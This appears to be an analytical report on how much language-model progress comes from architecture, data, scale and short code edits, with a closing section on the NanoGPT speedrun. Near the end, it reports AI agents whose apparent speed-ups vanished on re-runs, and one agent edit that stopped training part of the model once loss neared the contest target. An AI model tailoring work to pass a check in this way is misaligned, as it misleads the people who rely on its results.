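Sanderson and colleagues also tested two changes that they expected to help only at scale. Multi-query attention shares one set of keys and values across all heads, and sparse attention lets each token attend to only some of the earlier ones. In the small model, both were clearly worse than the baseline, with gains of 0.67 and 0.52. In the larger model, the reported gains are 0.93 and 0.96, but these are inconsistent with the reported losses. Both versions finished with a lower loss than the baseline, sparse attention by 0.12, which by the team's definition means a gain of at least 1. If the losses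 are correct, they would be stronger evidence than the gains that sparse attention improves with scale, though they come from one pair of runs.

### How a small difference in slope becomes a large factor

To find out which gains change with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to about 20 million. They tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture at 11 widths, then fitted the reducible loss of the best models as A × C^−α, with a floor of 1.9:

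| Architecture | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with one layer | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two Transformers and a version of the modern one trained with SGD have nearly the same slope. The LSTM's slope is clearly shallower.

The fitted lines show how much compute an LSTM would need to match a Retro Transformer. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the 2023 budget in the team's calculation, the Transformer's reducible loss is 74.9 × (1.3 × 10²²)^−0.089, or 0.81. For the LSTM to reach 0.81, it needs (39.7/0.81)^(1/0.067) FLOPs, which is about 1.8 × 10²⁵. The ratio is about 1,400. The same calculation at other budgets gives:

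| Budget in FLOPs | LSTM loss | Retro Transformer loss | Compute the LSTM needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 5.82 | 5.36 | 6.5 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 4.78 | 4.20 | 29 times |
| 10¹⁹ | 4.02 | 3.43 | 130 times |
| 10²¹ | 3.46 | 2.91 | 600 times |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.21 | 2.71 | 1,400 times |

The difference in loss stays between about 0.46 and 0.59 throughout, but the compute needed to close it grows because both curves flatten. At 10¹⁵ FLOPs, loss is still falling quickly, so a modest amount of extra training lowers the LSTM's loss by half a point. At 10²², the same reduction takes three more orders of magnitude of compute.

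When the lines aren't parallel, the compute ratio also depends on which model's budget is fixed. If the LSTM gets the 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the Transformer can match it with about 1/230 of that. The published constants reproduce the team's totals only when the Transformer's budget is fixed, so those totals use the larger of the two ratios.

### Dividing up the 3,360-fold gain

Using unrounded constants, the team estimates a 1,309-fold gain from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer. It splits this into a factor of 3.7 for the Chinchilla correction and a factor of 352 for the switch to a Transformer that follows the Kaplan rule. Everything else in the account contributes a factor of about 2.6. This includes a factor of roughly 2 for mixture of experts, which is an estimate from the literature. Dividing that out leaves a factor of about 1.3 for the four edits.

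Since the gains multiply, the fairest way to divide them is to count doublings. The total of 3,360 is 11.7 doublings:

| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share, counted from the LSTM | Share, counted from the first Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Kaplan-style Transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72% | not included |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla split | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% | 58% |
| Mixture of experts | about 2 | 1.0 | 9% | 31% |
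| SwiGLU, pre-norm with RMSNorm, rotary positions, cosine schedule | about 1.3 | 0.4 | 3% | 12% |

The four edits therefore account for 3–4% of the gain since the LSTM. The gain since the Transformer is only about 10×, and the edits account for an eighth of it. The Chinchilla correction is also a short code change, and including it raises the share of short changes to about a fifth of the gain since the LSTM and more than two-thirds of the gain since the Transformer.

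The four edits' share of the progress could be higher. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from the edits as the same at every budget because the slopes of the two Transformers are similar, 0.093 and 0.089. But they extrapolate the LSTM's slope over many orders of magnitude. Treating the smaller difference between the Transformers' slopes the same way would roughly double the gain from the edits between 10¹⁵ and 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, to about 2.7. The edits would then make up a third of the progress since the Transformer and about 11% of the progress since the LSTM. However, a slope difference of 0.004 could also come from slightly better tuning of one recipe, so the higher share is only a possibility.

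The four edits' share could be lower if mixture of experts contributed more than 2×, which the team chose as a conservative figure. A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, MIT FutureTech's post about its own paper, explains why some studies find smaller gains. With the same compute, an ordinary Transformer and a mixture of experts do best with very different amounts of text per active parameter, so a comparison that doesn't give each its best amount underestimates the difference. Forethought cites *Towards Greater Leverage*, which estimates a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOPs, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts*, which estimates 20× at only 10²⁰. In both, the gain grows with compute. At 7×, the total since the Transformer would be about 34×, and the four edits would make up 7–8% of it.

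Byrnes reaches a similar total with a rougher estimate. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he takes a figure of less than 1.5× for the short edits from Gundlach's team, raises the figure for mixture of experts to 3× because DeepSeek's version has extra refinements, and includes another factor of 2 for tricks the team didn't test. Multiplying these gives about 9×, which he rounds to 10×, not counting the Chinchilla correction.

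### How far the lines can be trusted

The final experiments ran for three days on eight V100 processors, which were already several generations old. No LSTM run used as much as 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so the 2023 figure relies on extending the LSTM's line by more than five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI, reviewing the first version of the paper, called this extrapolation heroic and pointed out that the relationship between gains and scale might change at larger scales.

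The team widened and narrowed the gap between the slopes by a quarter to test how much the total depends on it. This shifted the LSTM's exponent by only about 0.006, but the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. That range exaggerates the uncertainty because the calculation leaves the coefficient A unchanged. A steeper slope with the old coefficient puts the LSTM's loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs at about 4.6, whereas the fit to the actual runs gives 5.3. When the team instead kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs and changed only the slope beyond it, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

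The shares are much steadier than the total. Across that second range, the four edits make up about 2.5% to 4% of the gain since the LSTM. Their share of the gain since the Transformer doesn't depend on the LSTM's slope.

Revisions to the paper have also moved the total far more than the share due to the two scale-dependent changes. Gundlach and colleagues gave a total of 6,930 for the same period in an earlier abstract, about twice the current figure. Discussions of the first version cite more than 20,000, partly because that version extrapolated to a larger budget, around 10²³ FLOPs. The share went from 91% in MIT FutureTech's post to 88% now.

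Some features of the set-up favour the LSTM in this comparison, and others count against it. Passages of 128 tokens favour it. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predict tokens early in a passage as well as Transformers do and fall behind only on later ones, so longer passages would probably have widened the gap. But the LSTM's training traced errors back through only 32 tokens, which makes longer connections harder to learn. Gundlach and colleagues also found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs. Researchers took years to find good settings for large Transformers, and similar effort might have steepened the LSTM's line. Adding a second layer made the LSTM worse at every size.

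Evidence from speech models supports the direction of the result but suggests a smaller effect. *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021) reports exponents of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for Transformers, with the LSTMs ahead at small sizes. At those rates, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's budget would multiply its advantage by about 1.5, compared with the 2.1 implied by the text experiments. Over five orders of magnitude, the advantage would grow 8-fold at the speech rate and 44-fold at the text rate.

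Translation results provide a check at a larger compute budget. Sanderson and colleagues estimate from published training compute that the 2017 Transformer was 20 to 50 times as efficient as competing models. The base model used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and at that budget the fitted lines predict about a 90-fold advantage over an LSTM. The two figures are reasonably close, given that the competing models weren't plain LSTMs and that the 50-fold estimate compares one Transformer with an ensemble.

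The Transformer's advantage also depends on the baseline, which in the scaling runs was a plain LSTM of a kind available in 2012. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a redesigned LSTM reaches a lower training loss than Transformers at the same compute. If that holds at larger scales, the factor of 352 measures the weakness of one early recurrent design, and attention may have been only one way to overcome it.

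The account leaves out some kinds of progress. The team did not test datasets or tokenizers, but estimates from other studies that better data contributes about 3× and better tokenizers about 1.6×. Including both would bring the total to roughly 16,000, close to the 22,000 from the statistical fit. Both numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so the match is less impressive than it looks. The account also doesn't count that RMSNorm and schedules make training more reliable, and it stops in 2023, so it excludes Muon and training with reinforcement learning.

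### The same algorithms at a fixed budget

Progress looks much slower at small compute scales. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9× efficiency gain from the LSTM to the modern Transformer at a loss of 5.3, which a Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOPs. Including their estimates for mixture of experts, data and tokenizers brings the gain to 76×. They calculate that at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade when hardware improved about 32-fold.

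Forethought makes the same comparison over time, using totals from the first version of the paper. With compute budgets growing as they actually did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With the budget held at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from switching to the Transformer.

Measuring at a fixed compute budget also changes the short edits' share of the total gain. At 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the Chinchilla correction brings almost no gain. The remaining gains since the Transformer are about 2× from mixture of experts, if it brings its full gain at that size, and 1.3× from the four edits. The edits are no more useful than before, but their share rises from an eighth to more than a quarter because the scale-dependent gain has disappeared.

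Measured rates of progress also depend on the reference model. The series of mixture-of-experts models gains 63% a year against an LSTM and nothing against an ordinary Transformer, and its rate is different again against a Transformer that follows the Kaplan rule. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that someone could measure rapid progress against a fixed old algorithm for years without any improvement over current models.

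This makes it hard to divide the gain between the algorithm and compute. On the fitted lines, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM was already 6.5× at 10¹⁵ FLOPs. It grew another 200-fold as compute budgets increased, with no change to the algorithm, but spending the same budgets on LSTMs would not have produced that growth. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, calls hardware and algorithms complements for this reason. He helped run the experiments on GPT-2 and guesses that scale-dependent advances account for about 99% of the cumulative gain.

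Larger budgets may also make good ideas easier to recognize. A new method has to beat a baseline that researchers have tuned for years, and that tuning can hide a small gain. Forethought imagines a world that reached 2026 without discovering the Transformer. Even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM there by perhaps 100×, instead of the 1,000× from a good one, and the gain would be obvious. A short edit worth 1.2× at every budget would not become that obvious in larger training runs.

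## Training old and new recipes on old and new data

Gundlach and colleagues kept the training text fixed while they changed the model, so their figure of about 3× for better data came from other studies. In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment that varied both, training model recipes from 2019 to 2025 on text collections from the same years. At their largest budget, the newest text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and the newest recipe a gain of 3.7.

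### The case for data

The experiment closely follows a proposal that Beren Millidge made a year earlier in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. His main example compares two model families, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen3. He argues that they have practically the same architecture and training set-up, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages. Qwen3 was trained on more text, including a great deal of synthetic (machine-written) mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which is much closer to what benchmarks test.

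Millidge compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over generations. He expects that Llama 2 would still do better on subjects nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008. He also points to the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-written and human-labelled training examples. Each took in around $1 billion, most of it, as far as he could tell, from large AI laboratories.

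The example doesn't isolate the effect of data, because the two families also differ in training compute. It also combines two effects of data. A model can learn more per token from better text, and text that resembles the test can raise the score without making the model better at much else.

In a forum exchange on Byrnes's post, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a commenter raised a similar case as evidence of hidden algorithmic gains. He noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, on the HellaSwag benchmark with roughly a tenth of the compute. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books as the Pile, which the other two used. He accepted that unpublished know-how could also explain the result, but thought the result slightly favoured the data explanation,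 since Gopher was the oldest of the three.

### How the experiment worked

Patel and Han used seven recipes and seven text collections. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and differ in features such as the optimizer, schedule, starting values, position method, activation function and normalization. Most of these are short code changes. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that received enough upvotes on Reddit. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on far larger web crawls and selects text with a classifier trained to predict what will improve a model's results.

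Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer, passages of 2,048 tokens and batches of 262,144 tokens. At each of five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the team tried several model sizes and chose the one with the lowest loss on unseen text from the same collection. Each combination of recipe and data therefore got its own best split between model size and amount of training data, so the recipes' measured gain excludes the Chinchilla correction.

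The team tuned only the maximum learning rate. It searched for the best rate at five combinations of model size and training length, then fitted a formula to predict the best rate for other combinations. For OLMo-2, it used the rates Ai2 had published for small models. The team checked the chosen rates at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs and found them at or near the best. The shared batch size could still have suited some recipes better than others.

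Comparing models trained on different collections by their loss is unfair, because a model has lower loss on text like its training data. Patel and Han used scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. For a given amount of compute, they found the least compute the new version needed to match the old version's score. A gain of 12.0 at 10¹⁹ FLOPs means that a model trained on the new text needed only about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs to match the score of one trained on the old text with 10¹⁹.

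They left the token vectors out of the parameter count, as Kaplan's team had done. This probably exaggerates large gains slightly, since the uncounted final layer makes up a larger share of a small model.

### Do the two gains multiply?

Patel and Han describe the gains from recipes and data as mostly independent. Independent gains in compute should multiply, but these fall well short:

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year (one standard deviation) | Gain over six years |
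|---|---|---|
| New recipe | 1.24 (1.19–1.29) | 3.7 |
| New text | 1.51 (1.45–1.57) | 12.0 |
| Both, if the gains multiplied | 1.88 | 44 |
| Both, as measured | 1.57 (1.49–1.65) | about 15 |

The evidence that recipe and data have independent effects comes from a separate test at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, in which the team trained each of the 49 combinations once. The team then fitted a formula that adds a fixed number of points for the recipe to a fixed number for the data collection. This formula explained 88% of the variance in scores.

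Gains in score can add up at one compute budget even when the corresponding compute gains don't multiply. Suppose the old recipe on old text scores 40 at some budget, a new recipe adds 2 points, new text adds 4, and the two together add 6. If every curve rises by 4 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the separate compute gains are 10^(2/4), or about 3.2, and 10^(4/4), or 10, and the joint gain is their product, about 32. But if the curve for the combined version rises by 5 points per tenfold increase, the joint gain is only 10^(6/5), or about 16.

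The 88% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula has 13 free numbers for 49 scores and would explain about a quarter of the variance even if the scores were random. The unexplained 12% leaves a typical error of about 35% of the standard deviation of the scores, and the joint gain depends on the corner of the grid where the recipe and the data are both newest. Some of that error is noise, because each combination was run only once. The experiment therefore supports the weaker claim that a better recipe generally helps, whichever text the model trains on.

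Because the gains overlap, the division of credit also depends on which update comes first. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 pair, updating the recipe first gives 3.7× from the recipe and then about 4× from the data. Updating the data first gives 12× from the data and then only 1.25× from the recipe. Counted in doublings, data's share of the joint gain is 52% in the first order and 92% in the second, averaging 72%. So data contributed more at this scale, but how much more is uncertain.

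The recipe gain of 3.7 is well above the 1.33 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for four edits combined. Patel and Han tested more changes, used larger models and measured benchmark scores instead of loss, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

### What these benchmarks and budgets miss

The results depend heavily on the choice of test. The Pile is newer than OpenWebText but did much worse on OLMES. Patel and Han attribute this to its 22 varied sources, which include scientific papers, code, patents and legal opinions and may do little to help a model answer English multiple-choice questions. A coding test would probably have ranked the collections differently. UltraFineWeb's makers chose text for its effect on model performance, so some of its gain may come from aiming at tests like OLMES.

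A commenter in *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data* argues that the benefits of better data are especially likely to show up in practical tasks, so estimates based on loss may miss much of them. This may partly explain why Gundlach's figure for data was 3× and this one is 12×.

Noise affected the recipes too. The recipe from GPT-NeoX, an open model by EleutherAI, scored below the older GPT-2 recipe at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, although it had a lower loss on held-out text and did better at smaller budgets. Patel and Han say the true uncertainty in the recipe gains is larger than their error bars because they tuned so little.

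The experiments could not measure several kinds of progress. They used short passages and a shared tokenizer, which excluded gains in handling long passages and gains from better tokenizers. They counted only training compute, which left out reductions in the compute needed to run the finished model. Some recipe changes also help mainly by making larger training runs possible. The measured joint rate of 1.57× a year is therefore well below the roughly 3× in earlier statistical estimates.

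### Would the gain from data last in larger models?

Patel and Han suspect that better text matters less as models grow, because a large model has capacity to spare for poor text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) supports this view. Training on unfiltered web text hurt performance when compute was low, but large models that trained on it for long enough matched those trained on filtered text, and even benefited from text that filters would remove.

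Strict filtering also leaves less text, which developers then have to repeat. Patel and Han say that repeating filtered text dozens of times works worse than using a larger, lower-quality collection. With fewer repetitions, the filtered text can work better. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found that ten passes through a strictly filtered collection beat one pass through the ten-times-larger collection it came from, provided the weight decay suited the repetition. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) also found that filtering helped at every model size tested, up to 2.7 billion parameters.

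A simple theory predicts that the gain from better data does not change with scale. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) treats poor text as a smaller amount of clean text, so that D tokens of quality Q work like D × g(Q) clean ones, where g(Q) is 1 for perfectly clean text and lower otherwise. If each new token is equivalent to k old ones, training on D new tokens gives the same loss as training on kD old ones, which would take 6N × kD FLOPs instead of 6ND. The compute gain is therefore a factor of k at every budget, as long as there is enough text. But the paper tested its formula by adding artificial noise to translations and web text. Real filters also remove variety, which a large model may be able to use.

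At larger budgets, however, the quantity of newer text would matter as well as its quality. At 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOPs trains a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply without repetition. A budget of 10²² FLOPs would require about 180 billion tokens, or 20 passes through OpenWebText. The experiment therefore measured mainly the quality of newer text.

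### Comparing collections under one recipe

Larger models provide a partial check. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text and fixed the training recipe at each of five scales, so only the text varied. They filtered this pool to make their best collection, DCLM-Baseline. They compared models on CORE, an average over 22 tasks on which 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

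A seven-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline scored 44.1. A model of the same size trained on twice as many tokens from FineWeb-Edu, another heavily filtered collection, scored 41.9. DCLM-Baseline therefore had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 2 over FineWeb-Edu. A model trained on 280 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline scored 50.8% on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 2 of the same size scored 45.8% with about seven times the compute. The sevenfold figure reflects differences in recipe as well as data, and Llama 2 scored higher on the full set of 53 tasks.

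Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the scores. When the team removed passages that overlapped with MMLU and trained again, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 52.7%. The ranking of ten curation methods was fairly stable across model sizes. Results at 400 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with those at seven billion, and the correlation rose to 0.98 for results at three billion. But a stable ranking doesn't show that the gains stay the same size.

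Allen-Zhu's study of Canon layers, which pass information directly between neighbouring tokens, allows a comparison of text, training set-up and architecture on one average of ten benchmarks. All these models had eight billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens:

| Change | Score before | Score after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu to DCLM | 53.2 | 57.0 | 3.8 |
| DCLM to Nemotron-CC | 57.0 | 60.1 | 3.1 |
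| Nvidia's training set-up to Allen-Zhu's, both on Nemotron-CC | 60.1 | 62.6 | 2.5 |
| Adding Canon layers | 62.6 | 63.6 | 1.0 |

The first two rows are Nvidia's own results for its collection, and the scores in the third row come from different evaluations, so small differences mean little. But changing the text changed the score nearly seven times as much as adding the layers did. Allen-Zhu concludes that any comparison of architectures must use the same text. His ordinary model came within 0.6 points of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has the same shape but was trained on about 15 times as many tokens.

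### Is a data filter a short code change?

The filter behind DCLM-Baseline is a small classifier that looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It learns from about 400,000 documents, half of them labelled as good examples and half drawn at random from the web. It then scores every document in the collection, and the developer keeps the top 10%. With the fastText library, training it takes one line:

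```
model = fasttext.train_supervised("examples.txt", wordNgrams=2)
```

Li and colleagues kept this code the same and changed only the good examples. The CORE scores of the resulting seven-billion-parameter models were:

| Source of the good examples | CORE score |
|---|---|
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| A mixture like the one used for GPT-3 | 37.5 |
| Instructions with answers, and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations | 41.0 |

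The difference of 6.3 points comes entirely from the labels. In the same study, doubling the training text raised the score by 3.2 points for FineWeb-Edu and 4.8 for DCLM-Baseline. At those rates, choosing better examples improved the score as much as using roughly 2.5 to 4 times the compute, without any change to the code. The choice wasn't obvious, since Li and colleagues found that human judgments of quality were of limited value for picking good training text.

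*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes such filters as bootstrapping, in which a small set of good text provides the signal and a large collection provides the coverage. The filter's few lines count as a short code change under the definition used here, which excludes data, but most of their effect depends on the examples and on the text available to select from.

Other improvements to data are code changes. Web pages are stored as HTML, and a program has to extract the readable text. Models with 1.4 billion parameters scored 20.7 when trained on text that the web archive Common Crawl had extracted in advance, and 24.1 or 24.5 when trained on text from two other extraction programs. Switching programs takes only a few lines of code and uses the same web pages. Some of the 12× that Patel and Han attribute to data may therefore come from short edits outside the training program.

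### Synthetic text and distillation

Most of the collections Patel and Han tested select text from the same web archive, and they didn't study synthetic data. Nemotron-CC combines filtering with rewriting by a language model, so its lead of about three points over DCLM gives only a rough idea of what rewriting can add. To explain how rewriting helps, Allen-Zhu cites his earlier experiments. A model that had seen a fact 100 times in the same words often couldn't use it to answer a question, but could once the training text stated the fact in varied ways.

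Compute figures for training on synthetic text often omit the compute used to generate it. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) leaves out the FLOPs spent on paraphrases because a developer can generate them separately from training. Per parameter, generating a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on it, so a generator three times the size of the new model uses as much compute to write each token as the new model uses to train on it once. Reusing the same synthetic text spreads the generation compute over more training.

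Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, raises the same problem. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of its training compute. Because BERT had to be trained first, the two models together took 103% of BERT's training compute. Distillation therefore lets developers repeat a result with less compute than it took to reach it the first time. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the fall in the cost of running models at a given level of ability.

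When compute is plentiful but text is scarce, code changes can substitute for more data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) combined repeated text, stronger regularization (penalties that limit overfitting), larger models and ensembles (which average the predictions of several models). They estimate that, with 200 million tokens, the best achievable result would match a baseline given 5.17 times as much data. They then distilled an ensemble into a model one-eighth its size, which kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit. These changes are simple, but they save text by using more compute, so a compute-equivalent gain would not measure their value.

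Anson Ho considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of Millidge's case, but he isn't convinced that they account for the very fast rates of progress estimated in statistical studies. Some of those studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

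## Which changes survive in speed contests and in large models

The training code people use is another kind of evidence. Contestants in public speed contests keep an edit only if it saves time, and developers of large models keep one only if they trust it in a run that costs millions of dollars. These records don't isolate the effect of each edit as cleanly as an ablation does, but they show which edits people chose when a mistake would have lost them time or money.

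### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest GPT-2, and must reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a set of filtered web pages. Contestants may change almost anything except the text. They must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that the average loss meets the target.

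The starting point was a GPT-2 replication by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which took 45 minutes in May 2024. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported a record of 77.34 seconds, about 35 times as fast. The record table in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the project's documentation from February 2025, covers the first 21 records. These are the five largest steps:

| Record | Main changes | Minutes | Speed-up | Rough size of the edit |
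|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Squared ReLU, query-key normalization, some matrices started at zero, padded token table | 22.3 → 15.2 | 1.47 | One to three lines each |
| 2 | Rotary positions, tuned learning rate | 45 → 31.4 | 1.43 | A few lines and one number |
| 12 | FlexAttention, with passages of 64,000 tokens instead of 1,024 | 7.2 → 5.03 | 1.43 | A few dozen lines that call a large library |
| 9 | Extra skip connections, momentum warm-up, a cap on output scores | 10.8 → 8.2 | 1.32 | A few lines each |
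| 3 | Muon | 31.4 → 24.9 | 1.26 | About 14 lines for the central routine |

The sizes are estimates for the core of each edit, not counts of changed lines. Together these five steps made training five times as fast. Some other edits were even shorter. Lowering the cap on output scores from 30 to 15 changed one number and cut training time from 3.57 to 3.4 minutes. Installing a newer version of PyTorch cut training time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes.

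The record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025), contestants had already applied most of the well-known techniques by then, and many of the later improvements came from ideas that nobody had published outside the project.

### What the records consist of

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, used an AI coding tool to help classify the first 77 records, which together gave a 31× speed-up. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries contributed 6.7×, adapted ideas 3.0× and ideas invented in the contest 1.6×. These factors multiply, so counted in doublings, imports account for more than half the gain and inventions for about a seventh. Only one of the first 20 records, the introduction of Muon, was an invention, compared with a third of the later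 ones.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach had the AI model Claude assign each record to a single category of change, such as architecture, optimizer or systems, and checked a sample against the logs. He found that architecture changes contributed the most speed-up. The method is crude for records that combine several changes. Record 5, for example, contains four edits, and the contest results don't show how much each contributed to its 1.47× speed-up.

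Gundlach also estimated that nearly all of the saving came from doing less arithmetic rather than doing it faster. By his estimate, which relied on AI tools to reconstruct the FLOPs of each run, everything other than a reduction in FLOPs contributed only about 1.1× over the whole contest. The project's own figures are consistent with this. At the three-minute record, training used 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, a 13.7-fold reduction, while the time fell 15-fold, so the time per token fell by a factor of only about 1.1.

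But that is a net figure, which understates the contribution of systems work. Spreading Muon's calculations across the eight processors, upgrading PyTorch and storing intermediate results at lower precision sped up training by 1.16×, 1.09× and 1.05× respectively, or 1.33× together. Other edits must have offset most of that gain by making each step less efficient. Muon's update, for example, was slow until contestants distributed it. The starting program was also already well optimized, so the contest can't measure how much systems work achieved before 2024.

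### Seven years of progress in two

The starting program used a 2019 model design, so contestants could begin by adding improvements that the field had found since. This helps explain why their speed-up of more than 30× in two years looks much faster than the other estimates of algorithmic progress. Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, which gives about 1.6× a year.

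A rate of 1.6× a year is still more than his earlier experiments would predict. It implies a gain of almost 7× between 2019 and 2023, while the experiments imply 2.85× at this scale. He suggests that some contest edits work only at one size, that contestants have fitted the program too closely to the target, and that his experiments probably missed some real innovations. Part of the apparent gap also arises because the comparison assumes steady progress, while Muon and the contest's other inventions all came after 2023.

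The best evidence that the gains carry over to larger models comes from October 2024, when contestants enlarged the model to 1.5 billion parameters. The record then stood at 12 to 13 minutes, about 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the starting program. The enlarged model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. That is a 2.5-fold gain, so most of the improvement remained after a twelvefold increase in size. The drop may not be due to size alone, because the first gain is in the time to reach a loss and the second is in the cost of reaching a test score. The project's maintainer, Keller Jordan, expects some edits to fail in large models, especially those that impose extra structure, such as the cap on output scores.

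That cap did work in one larger model family, Google's Gemma 2, whose models have up to 27 billion parameters. But Google replaced it with query-key normalization in Gemma 3.

### What a fifteen-line record cost

A record from May 2026 shows how much failed work can lie behind a short edit. djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, describes how three students at Yale lowered the time from about 81.8 to 81.2 seconds. Their edit builds on a method called exclusive self-attention. The output of an attention layer partly repeats the current token's own value vector, although the residual path already carries similar information. The edit removes some of that repetition:

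```
u = v / v.norm(dim=-1, keepdim=True)
y = y - tanh(alpha) * (y * u).sum(-1, keepdim=True) * u
```

Here `y` is the attention output, `v` is the value vector and `alpha` is a learned number for each head. Because `alpha` starts at zero, the edit has no effect at first, and during training the model learns how much to remove. An earlier version removed the whole repeated part in three layers, and its average loss stayed just above the target. With learned strengths in six layers, which added 36 parameters, the students could cut training from 1,440 steps to 1,410 and still meet the target. The same cut without the edit gave a loss of 3.2832, which is too high. The students changed about 15 lines of code.

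They had already tried about two dozen other ideas. About a third failed in a single run, and most of the rest failed in repeated runs. The failures include four optimizers, among them AdEMAMix, which performed best in the 720-million-parameter tests by Semenov's team. AdEMAMix relies on a very slow average of past gradients, and the contest's run of fewer than 1,500 steps ends before that average becomes useful. Another idea shortened the passages early in training. This made each step faster, but the software had to recompile the program whenever the length changed, which took more time than the faster steps saved.

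djdumpling draws a general lesson from these failures. A replacement must beat a component that skilled people have tuned for months, whereas an addition that starts at zero only has to improve on nothing. This would also help explain why so few changes passed the shared re-tests at Google and Tencent, where many of the candidates replaced part of a mature design.

In a later study, METR (2026) estimated that 82 records took about 1,650 hours of work, worth $250,000 at $150 an hour. A 1% speed-up cost about $200 up to record 19 and about $2,500 after that, because contestants had run out of known techniques to import. The two contributors METR interviewed said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One spent 40 hours on a record that an AI judge estimated had taken 7, because the final edit was so small. Each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on processors across all their records.

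These figures are rough. METR had an AI model estimate the hours from the code and discussion for each record, then multiplied the total by 1.58 to match what the two contributors remembered about six of the records. The estimate also leaves out the research behind the imported ideas and most of the work by people who never set a record. Even so, contestants cut the time by 57% after record 19, with no single step cutting it by more than 8%. Small gains that a re-test with one run would miss added up, at least at this size.

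### Automated search

Short edits that take a minute or two to test are well suited to automated search. The first systematic test of this approach, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), gave AI agents 19 tasks. In each, the agent received the training program behind one record and had to reproduce the next improvement, sometimes with hints that ranged from pseudocode to a description like a research paper. The agents struggled even with detailed hints, although the improvements were already public.

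Newer models have produced small gains. METR gave six of them up to $10,000 each, including the cost of processors, to improve on record 78. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR ran their programs again. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real speed-up of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The contest's maintainer judged that about 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from edits worth accepting. He rejected some edits as too brittle, such as one that stopped training part of the model once the loss was within 0.001 of the target. He described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models.

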